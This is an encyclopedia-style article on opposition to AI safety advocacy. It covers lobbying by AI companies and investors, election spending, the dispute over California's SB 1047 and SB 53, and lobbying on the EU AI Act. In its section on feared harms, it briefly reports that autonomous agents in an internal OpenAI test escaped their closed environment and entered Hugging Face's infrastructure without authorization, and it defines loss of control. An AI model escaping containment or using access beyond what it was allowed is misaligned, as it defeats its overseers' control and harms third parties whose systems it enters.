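# Opposition to AI safety advocacy from industry and political actors

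## What AI safety advocates want and who opposes them

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade governments, companies or the public to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. It became a political cause in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. That March, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to pause work for six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading developer paused. Advocates have since asked for measures ranging from incident reports to a ban on superintelligence. Their opponents include some of the world's richest companies, several of those companies' investors, and politicians from both major American parties.

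### The feared harms and the proposed rules

Advocates worry about catastrophic risk, the chance of mass casualties or very large damage, though each law sets its own threshold. Such harm could come from misuse, as when someone with little training uses a model to design a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. It could also come from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it in time. In a minor precedent for loss of control, autonomous agents escaped the closed environment of an internal OpenAI test in July 2026 and entered the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorization. OpenAI acknowledged the episode, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

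Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and the frontier developers that train them. Many resemble rules that already apply to drug makers or airlines. Advocates want developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, publish a plan for what they will do if the tests find any, report serious incidents to the government, and let outside auditors check that they followed the plan. Liability rules would make a developer pay for certain harms, which would give it a reason to be careful even where no one inspects its work.

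These demands no longer come only from safety campaigners. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. It also reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan's version would preempt, or displace, only state laws weaker than the federal one. Companies that want one national rule dislike this approach, known as floor preemption, because it lets states set stricter rules.

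Pacing is the most contested request. It means slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up, and some advocates would go as far as a halt. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes what a strict version would require. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about AI for longer than most. Governments would ban training runs above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation such as 10^26 operations. They would also gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track the production of new chips, restrict research that makes training cheaper, and let rival states verify all these measures. People could keep using existing systems.

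The restriction on research is less extreme than it sounds, because a fixed computation threshold would soon miss the models it was meant to catch. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by anywhere from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take a tenth of that in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. Barnett adds that slowing AI requires largely the same machinery as halting it, and treats this as a reason to build that machinery early, though an opponent can treat it as a reason to resist even mild monitoring.

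### What the opponents object to

Some opponents deny that the risk is real, or that it is large enough to act on. They often point out that experts once warned of nuclear accidents, famines and computer failures, and the worst did not happen. A past warning may have been a false alarm, meaning the harm would not have occurred even if nobody had acted, or the harm may have been averted because people did act. The disaster is absent either way, so each case has to be examined before it can count as evidence. Advocates rely on the precautionary principle, the view that a plausible threat of serious harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved the harm. Opponents answer that restrictions also do harm, for instance by delaying a medicine, and that the principle would forbid almost anything if applied without weighing that harm.

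Other opponents accept the risk but object to a particular law, and could still support a different one. They say that the law's threshold is in the wrong place, that developers would be liable for what strangers do with their models, or that each state will write its own rules. Much of the argument over SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was of this kind.

Opponents also attack the advocates themselves. Many safety groups take money from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and opponents portray these groups as tools of a few billionaires. Opponents also accuse them of helping large developers toward regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the firms it governs rather than the public. It is fair to ask who funds a group, but its funding has no bearing on whether a model can help somebody make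 a pathogen.

### Who the opponents are and what they stand to gain

Venture investors hold shares in many young AI companies, and their returns depend on how fast those companies grow. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest, first registered to lobby in Washington in the third quarter of 2023 (Axios, *Tech lobbying watch*, 2023). It spent $950,000 on lobbying that year and $1.7 million the next (Axios, *2024 tech lobbying in review*, 2025). Such investors say that testing and paperwork would crush start-ups and protect incumbents. Applying the rules only above a compute threshold addresses only part of this complaint. Start-ups seldom train at that scale, but many build on large models that others have released.

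Frontier developers have the most direct stake. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion and are moving toward going public, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). A delayed release reduces their revenue and weakens their market position. In June 2026, the US government stopped the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) lists this intervention among the reasons for that summer's lobbying. Developers can also benefit from rules that smaller rivals find harder to meet.

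Meta is known in AI for its open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A publisher cannot recall such a model. Barnett notes that the largest ones take up about a terabyte, small enough for a cheap disk, and says that releasing a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. A law that held publishers responsible for every later modification would therefore burden Meta far more than a company that keeps its models on its own servers. Meta also plans very large data centers, and Built In's *Meta Is Spending Millions to Bend America’s AI Policy to Its Will* links the company's support for light regulation to the ease of building them.

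Nvidia designs the chips that most developers train on, so slower training means fewer orders. Its larger dispute has been over American controls on sales of its best chips to China, which cost it an estimated $50 billion, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by chief executive Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell one advanced chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

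That decision shows how the politicians' aims can conflict. Those who oppose safety rules usually say they want economic growth or a lead over China, and argue that regulation would sacrifice both. President Trump signed an order that same month aimed at limiting state AI laws. But selling chips to China promotes growth at some cost to the lead, and according to Lau and colleagues, members of both parties spent November 2026 trying to write stricter chip controls into the annual defense bill.

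Many opponents have no money at stake. Libertarians object to any rule that requires inventors to get permission, because officials are seldom blamed for useful inventions that their rules prevent. Some researchers doubt that current methods will lead to systems that could escape human control. Others consider the subject a distraction. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell criticized the 2023 pause letter, which had cited their work, and Mitchell said that it overlooked people whom AI was already harming. These three oppose the advocates' priorities, but they also criticize the industry and often want more regulation of a different kind.

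People's interests can explain why they make an argument, but not whether it is true. Nvidia would say that export controls push China to build its own chips whether or not they do, so testing the claim requires looking at Chinese chip production. The same applies to safety advocates, whose salaries depend on donors who take the risk seriously. Motive does matter when a claim rests on trust. If a company says that its private tests found nothing alarming, and nobody else can run them, its stake in the result is a good reason to ask for an outside check.

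Companies are also on both sides. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI later joined Meta and Andreessen Horowitz in opposing state AI laws as an unworkable patchwork, and in March 2025 it offered the federal government collaboration in exchange for regulatory relief, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). On September 29, 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called the pact "morally binding." The promises overlap a good deal with what advocates request, but advocates want the measures to be compulsory.

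This may be hypocrisy, and in some cases probably is. But an executive can also sincerely believe that the technology is dangerous, that a rival will build it anyway, and that a given bill would hamper only the company that obeys it. Observers can tell the difference by checking whether the company ever backs a binding rule that goes against its own interests.

### Lobbying, elections and publicity

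Direct lobbying is best documented because American law requires quarterly disclosure. Of the latest totals below, Meta's comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, Google's and Microsoft's come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and the other three come from filings that Infobae reproduced.

| Company | Quarter of 2026 | Federal lobbying |
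|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million |
| Google | April–June | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | April–June | $2.69 million |
| Nvidia | July–September | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | July–September | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | July–September | $1.53 million |

The specialists still spend less than Meta or Google, but their spending has grown much faster. OpenAI spent $260,000 in all of 2023. In the first nine months of 2026, it spent about $3.75 million and Anthropic spent about $5.64 million. These totals add third-quarter spending to the half-year figures that PYMNTS relays. Meta spent about $19 million over the same months, including $7.1 million in the first quarter. In that quarter, the six companies in the table employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company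 Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in total, but the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million.

These lobbying figures don't measure money spent against AI safety. Exame points out that a filing names a subject without showing which side the company took or what resulted. Nvidia's lobbyists discussed 6G networks and quantum computing, and Anthropic's discussed children's online safety and who pays for data centers' electricity, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." That is an overstatement, since the same article acknowledges that some companies favor more oversight. Amba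 Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times, in remarks quoted by PYMNTS, that companies have lobbied for government support as much as against regulation.

Companies can lobby indirectly through trade groups. OpenAI and Apple, for example, are partners of Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby that Bloomberg Government describes as active on AI. When such a group opposes a bill, outsiders can rarely tell which members asked it to.

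Election spending influences who holds office in the first place. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. A dark money group is a nonprofit that pays for political messages without naming its donors. According to Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter campaign finance rules, AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors gave more than $180 million to groups of both types before the 2026 midterms. That total includes money from Anthropic, which has backed some binding safety rules, so the opposition gave less than the full amount. The opposition's best-known group was Leading the Future. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says the super PACs tied to OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

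The American Edge Project, a nonprofit that received $38 million from Facebook between late 2019 and early 2021, first advertised against antitrust bills. During a 2024 presidential debate, it ran an advertisement urging policymakers to protect America's lead in AI.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

Public comments are the most open channel. Before a federal agency issues a rule, it normally publishes a draft, and anyone may respond in writing. Scholars have feared that companies would dominate this process through "information capture," overwhelming officials with technical material that only the industry can produce.

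For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They discarded very short submissions and copies from letter-writing campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared groups of commenters after adjusting for comment length. A typical business comment cited about four sources. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade groups 1.7 times. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at roughly eight times the business rate. Trade groups cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and Tran and colleagues suspect that companies state their positions and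 leave the legal arguments to their trade associations.

They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups do. About half of business comments cited something the company itself had produced, but this share was not reliably different from that of other groups. Just 38 organizations, more of them civil society groups than businesses, accounted for 55 percent of all such self-citations.

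Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. This finding is limited because citations are an imperfect proxy for technical information, since a comment can be detailed without citing anything. The sample also covers all kinds of businesses commenting on all sorts of AI questions, and few of these businesses train frontier models. Supplying evidence is also different from influencing the outcome. Earlier research they review found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Tran and colleagues go further than their data when they suggest that the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a delaying tactic, since sparse citations are equally consistent with companies saving their best arguments for private meetings.

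## California's vetoed safety bill, SB 1047

Outsiders rarely learn what companies tell officials in private, but much of the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 took place in public letters that can be compared with the bill. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat who later ran for Congress, introduced the bill that February. Large developers had already promised the White House to test their models for dangerous abilities, and Wiener wanted to make that promise binding.

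### What the bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which rose only with inflation.

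SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms." These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, caused either by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill also covered other harms of similar gravity, but it excluded harms caused by information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

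Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety and security protocol, a written plan for tests and safeguards. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, and it could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of one. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model, and employees who reported dangers would have gained legal protection. The bill did not require developers to get a license, although Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that OpenAI's chief executive,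 Sam Altman, had recommended licensing to Congress.

If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum for a first violation would have been about $10 million. Courts could also have awarded damages and issued injunctions.

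Much of the public argument concerned earlier drafts. The March draft required a developer to determine that a model was safe before beginning to train it, according to an opposition letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies (CalChamber (2024)). The July draft required "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, would have created a regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and required company officers to certify their statements under penalty of perjury. In August legislators removed the division and the perjury penalty, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". They also narrowed the state's power to punish companies before any harm occurred and added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning.

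### The campaign against it

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Trade groups had opposed it since March, but more visible opposition came after the vote. Andreessen Horowitz launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters and a warning that the bill would give China the lead in AI. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organized a letter that roughly 140 of them signed. Both investors presented the bill as a scheme by market leaders to keep out small rivals. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* notes that both owned stakes in OpenAI, and that no large technology company had publicly supported the bill.

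IBM opposed the bill outright, and Google told legislators that it would make California one of the world's worst places to develop AI. Meta's Rob Sherman complained of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill but would if legislators accepted all its amendments. It wanted every large developer to publish a safety protocol. Before any catastrophe, the state would punish developers only for dishonesty about their protocols. After one, a developer whose poor protocol had contributed would share the liability. Legislators adopted many of these changes but kept the customer checks and the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. On August 21, its chief executive, Dario Amodei,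 wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," adding that the company was not certain (Anthropic (2024)). Supporters counted the letter as an endorsement, though it fell short of one.

OpenAI (2024) wrote on the same day to oppose the bill. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, argued that weapons risks were a national security matter for the federal government, that state laws would form a patchwork, and that engineers would leave California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was nearly right, since Kwon's complaint was about who should regulate. Kwon also listed federal bills that OpenAI supported. As he described them, they would back a federal safety institute, widen access to research computing and pay for education, and none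 would have required developers to test anything.

Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. In an August 7 letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren called the science of AI testing too immature to legislate on and the feared harms hypothetical. She also said that the bill required firms to adhere to federal guidance that did not exist. The final text only required developers to "consider" such guidance, and a federal agency had published a draft in July. On August 15, before the Legislature had finished with the bill, eight House members, including Lofgren, urged a veto. They called it unreasonable to expect developers to control everything users do, as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed."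 After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged "great improvements" but still wanted the state to defer to Congress.

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the amended version 30 to 9 the next day, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Both sides then appealed to Governor Gavin Newsom. The bill's supporters included Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Fourteen business groups signed a veto request from CalChamber (2024). Andreessen Horowitz had hired a Newsom confidant, Jason Kinney, as a lobbyist, and Ron Conway, an AI investor and major Democratic donor, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. These connections make private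 influence on Newsom plausible, but nobody outside his office can say how much they mattered.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29 for reasons that differed from OpenAI's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on more evidence.

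Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, doubts that anyone held the view about small models. But CalChamber had raised it with Newsom three weeks before the veto, and it has some merit. The bill itself fixed the $100 million floor, so the agency could not have regulated a cheaper model, however dangerous, and the computation needed for a given ability falls quickly. It is still a strange reason for a veto, because SB 1047 would not have left small models any less regulated than they already were.

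### Checking the claims against the text

In June, a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* warned that misrepresenting a model's abilities to the new regulator could send a developer to jail for perjury. That was a fair reading of the draft. Y Combinator's letter went much further, falsely claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software," as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. Perjury means lying under oath, and a developer who honestly failed to foresee misuse would not have lied.

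In a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct. The firm argued more persuasively that officers would have to swear to guesses about uncertain risks, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable danger. Legislators removed the bill's perjury clause two weeks later. The final bill required a signed statement of compliance and set only civil penalties.

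Andreessen Horowitz also wrote that even early-stage companies "routinely exceed" $100 million in training costs, citing several start-ups that had raised more than that from investors. But the bill's threshold applied to the cost of computation for one model, and a company that can spend that much on a single training run can probably afford compliance staff.

The firm predicted that falling computing prices would soon bring ordinary start-ups under the law, just as 1990s export controls on supercomputers would now cover a smartphone. But SB 1047 had a cost threshold as well as a computation threshold, and the comparison works only for the second. Once a run of 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, the bill would no longer have covered it. The letter had a stronger case on fine-tuning, for which the July draft set no minimum cost. Even so, the limit for fine-tuning was 3 × 10^25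 operations, and the letter cited only about three models in the world whose entire training had used that much.

The claim that the bill would crush start-ups was therefore greatly exaggerated with respect to the duties it placed on them. Start-ups had more reason to worry about their dependence on other companies' models. A court could order a developer to withdraw a model that many small firms had built on, and developers might stop giving their models away.

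Opponents also predicted that companies would leave California. Wiener answered that people had said the same about the state's 2018 privacy law, and that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. But the bill's definition of a developer does not mention California, and Andreessen Horowitz had some reason to expect a court challenge over the bill's geographic reach.

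The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said the shutdown rule would devastate the open-source community. Transformer calls this false because the rule exempted models outside the developer's control. The July draft was less clear. Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers noticed that it exempted modified copies in other people's hands but not the original model. The final bill exempted both.

Liability was harder to fix. The bill would have required developers to test for dangers from modified copies of their models, including copies with the safeguards removed, and to take reasonable care to prevent them. CalChamber gave the example of someone who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that its developer never used. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot stop such a person from using them, so it would have had to judge before release whether the model was acceptably safe even in the hands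 of someone who intended harm.

Most models in 2024 would probably have passed. Anthropic, which took these risks more seriously than most companies, wrote that July that current systems were mostly not yet capable of catastrophic harm. For a later model that could help someone make a pathogen, the bill might well have ruled out open release while allowing a closed one. "Impossible to release" was therefore an exaggeration, but the bill would have put open-weight developers at a disadvantage that grew as models improved. The Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) letter, which supported the bill's goals and asked for changes to protect open source, identified a real problem. Supporters can answer that a dangerous model should face a harder test if nobody can recall it after release.

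CalChamber exaggerated when it said developers would be liable "regardless of culpability." The bill's standard was reasonable care, and courts would have considered how good a developer's protocol was and how closely the developer followed it.

A coalition letter published by NetChoice (2024) said the bill's fundamental flaw was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. CalChamber compared the bill to holding an engine maker responsible for any dangerous car that someone later builds with the engine. This is a good argument for most harms from AI. For example, whether a model discriminates in hiring depends on how an employer uses it, and a hiring rule can apply to the employer.

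Punishing misuse works less well for the harms in SB 1047. Making biological weapons is already illegal, and one more offense is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder. The developer may be the last law-abiding party able to prevent the attack. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its product, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse. Lofgren and Eshoo suggested a more practical alternative, controlling the physical materials and equipment that a weapon requires. That could reduce the biological risk whether or not models are regulated, but it would do nothing to prevent a cyberattack.

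### The rival polls

Voters knew little about the bill, so pollsters had to describe it, and the answers depended largely on those descriptions. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors regulation, asked Californians in July about a law requiring safety tests and making developers liable if they failed to take precautions. Its question, in *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), also included opponents' warnings about red tape and companies leaving.

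Opponents released their own survey in August. They told respondents that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "orders from state bureaucrats," according to the part of the question that the forum user sl8 (2024) reproduced in *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill*. The bill did not cover small start-ups, so the question misdescribed it. AIPI then wrote a new question with Dean Ball, a researcher who opposed the bill, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

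| Poll (2024) | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 59% | 20% |
| Opponents' survey, August | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Dean Ball, joint wording | 62% | 25% |

The jointly worded poll deserves the most weight, and its result is close to that of AIPI's first poll. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports higher support, at 80 percent nationally and 77 percent in California. That group co-sponsored the bill and commissioned the national poll. A majority of Californians probably liked the idea once they heard both sides, but answers given just after reading a paragraph are weak evidence of how strongly people hold an opinion.

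### SB 53, the disclosure law of 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for advice on frontier models. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report, and Newsom signed it in late September 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, although some supporters of SB 1047 had warned the industry that it had rejected the mildest bill it would ever see.

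The later law, SB 53, kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. It dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the shutdown requirement, compulsory audits, customer checks by cloud companies and the liability provisions. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they don't cover a well-funded start-up with few sales. Companies generally have 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic had requested a year earlier. Wiener's office said the law turned the companies' voluntary commitments into legal requirements (Senator Scott Wiener's office), much as he had described SB 1047.

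Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, praising its reliance on disclosure and contrasting it with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." That criticism was harsher than Amodei's August 2024 letter, which said the amended SB 1047 let each company decide the details of its safety protocol.

OpenAI, which subpoenaed some of SB 53's supporters that year, asked Newsom to let companies comply with federal or European arrangements instead of separate California rules. After he signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a step toward harmony with federal policy. Meta also called it a positive step. Google did not campaign against it as openly as it had against SB 1047, but two trade groups it belongs to, Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, lobbied against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz approved of the allowances for start-ups but objected that the state was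 still regulating how companies develop AI.

Amodei warned in 2024 that disclosure alone might let companies declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53 goes a little further than disclosure because a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published plan, though the developer still decides how demanding that plan is.

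## Company lobbying on the European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed binding AI rules in April 2021, almost three years before Wiener introduced SB 1047. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted them as the AI Act in 2024. Companies lobbied on the Act throughout this process and still do. Most of the Act deals with everyday harms such as biased hiring software, so some of the companies' victories have not set back AI safety advocates.

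### What the Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It allows high-risk systems but sets requirements for them, such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. These systems either help with sensitive decisions, for instance about job applicants or loans, or serve as safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and disclose deepfakes. The Act places few obligations on most other AI systems.

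A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly, because the same model can write a birthday greeting or rank job applicants. Legislators eventually gave providers of such models separate duties. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its model's training content. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for Parliament, explains that if a model poses "systemic risk," its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risk, and protect the model against cyberattack. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties are the part of the Act closest to SB 1047 and SB 53.

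### American companies and the high-risk category

OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the official record, the employees worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September the company followed up with a seven-page paper, which TIME later obtained. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for modest uses in sensitive fields, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check.

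Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, compared these requests with the text Parliament approved in June 2023. That text left out the amendment and added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. It was Parliament's opening position for negotiations with the governments, although Perrigo calls it the final text. Both changes largely survived into the law. General-purpose models are not high-risk by default, and a company may decide for itself that its system poses no significant risk, even in a sensitive field, if it documents its reasons. Parliament's lawyers had warned that such self-assessment gave producers too much freedom.

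The results match OpenAI's requests, but Microsoft and Google had also argued that the burden should fall on whoever applies a model to a risky task. The argument also had merit, and legislators could have agreed with it without being lobbied. When Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed in March 2023 to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, the conservative member Axel Voss objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all.

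Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counts 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament registered between January and mid-October 2023. Companies and trade associations took part in 185 of them, and civil society groups in about a tenth. The busiest month was March, when the high-risk proposal appeared. Senior Commission officials held 84 of their 97 AI meetings with industry. The observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and its counts are better evidence of access than of persuasion, since few of the meetings have public minutes.

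Companies also lost on several points that autumn. Google and Microsoft wanted to delete the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, but the Act requires a public summary of training content. They wanted transparency rules to cover only images, audio and video, or only deepfakes, but the Act also requires that users be told when they are talking to a chatbot. Google asked negotiators to reject a special tier for the most capable models, but the Act includes one. Microsoft had more success with its request to remove references to independent experts. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, but the Act does not require outside evaluators. This was a larger loss for safety advocates than losing the high-risk label, which would have required risk management but was designed for uses such as hiring.

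### France, Germany and Italy

The governments of France, Germany and Italy raised the next challenge in November 2023, when they agreed on a joint paper supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built (Reuters, carried in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). They wanted no sanctions imposed at first. According to The Decoder, they argued that the Act should regulate applications instead of models, and they opposed rules that bound only the largest providers, which were mostly American, because customers might then trust smaller European providers less.

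Two European start-ups had pressed for much the same thing. Mistral, a French developer founded that spring, had 22 employees but unusual access to government. Its chief lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who held shares in the company. As a minister in 2022, O had called for more regulation, but in 2023 he helped organize a letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. In Germany, the developer Aleph Alpha met 12 times with ministers and state secretaries between June and November (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). In its lobby papers, the company asked officials to regulate the uses of models but not the models themselves, and the German government adopted that position.

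The evidence of influence is stronger here than for OpenAI, because papers and meetings connect particular companies to particular governments. After a dinner with President Macron, Stanislas Polu, a founder of the French start-up Dust, wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state announce a policy based on it the next. But France and Germany also wanted national AI industries for their own reasons. Ministers looking for a European rival to OpenAI may have needed little persuasion, and lobbying may mainly have supplied them with arguments.

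After 36 hours of talks that December, negotiators kept binding transparency duties for all general-purpose models and stricter duties for those above the computation threshold, rather than the pure self-regulation the three governments had wanted. They dropped most of the other requirements Parliament had sought, including checks on fundamental rights. Only GPT-4 met the threshold at the time, according to the observatory, but a fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable," and Aleph Alpha's founder acknowledged "significant improvements on the finish line."

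Two months later Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. People involved in the talks had noticed American companies lobbying less toward the end. That is consistent with the suspicion, but equally consistent with the American companies having seen that Mistral was making their case for its own reasons. The suspicion rests on timing, and the observatory cites no document that confirms it.

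### The code of practice

The Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice, which shows companies how to comply. Independent experts began drafting it in July 2024, with comments from about a thousand participants. Model providers had their own workshops with the drafters. Civil society groups got one only after the third draft, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

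Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask the drafters of the AI Act's Code of Practice to move large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks a provider must assess to an optional list, and the third draft did so. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, another lobby paper, found in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked that checks on copyrighted data require only "reasonable efforts," and the third draft used that phrase. Companies apparently concentrated on copyright. A nonprofit participant told the observatory that they also resisted outside evaluation, but much less fiercely.

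Each side accused the drafters of departing from the Act. Members of Parliament who had worked on the law wrote that the drafts were indirectly narrowing it (ANSA (2025)). Companies complained that the drafts went beyond it, for example by requiring third-party risk assessments that legislators had considered and rejected. The companies had a point about outside assessments, given what Microsoft and others had won in 2023. Such assessments may still be a good idea, but it is awkward to reverse one of a law's compromises in a code meant to explain that law.

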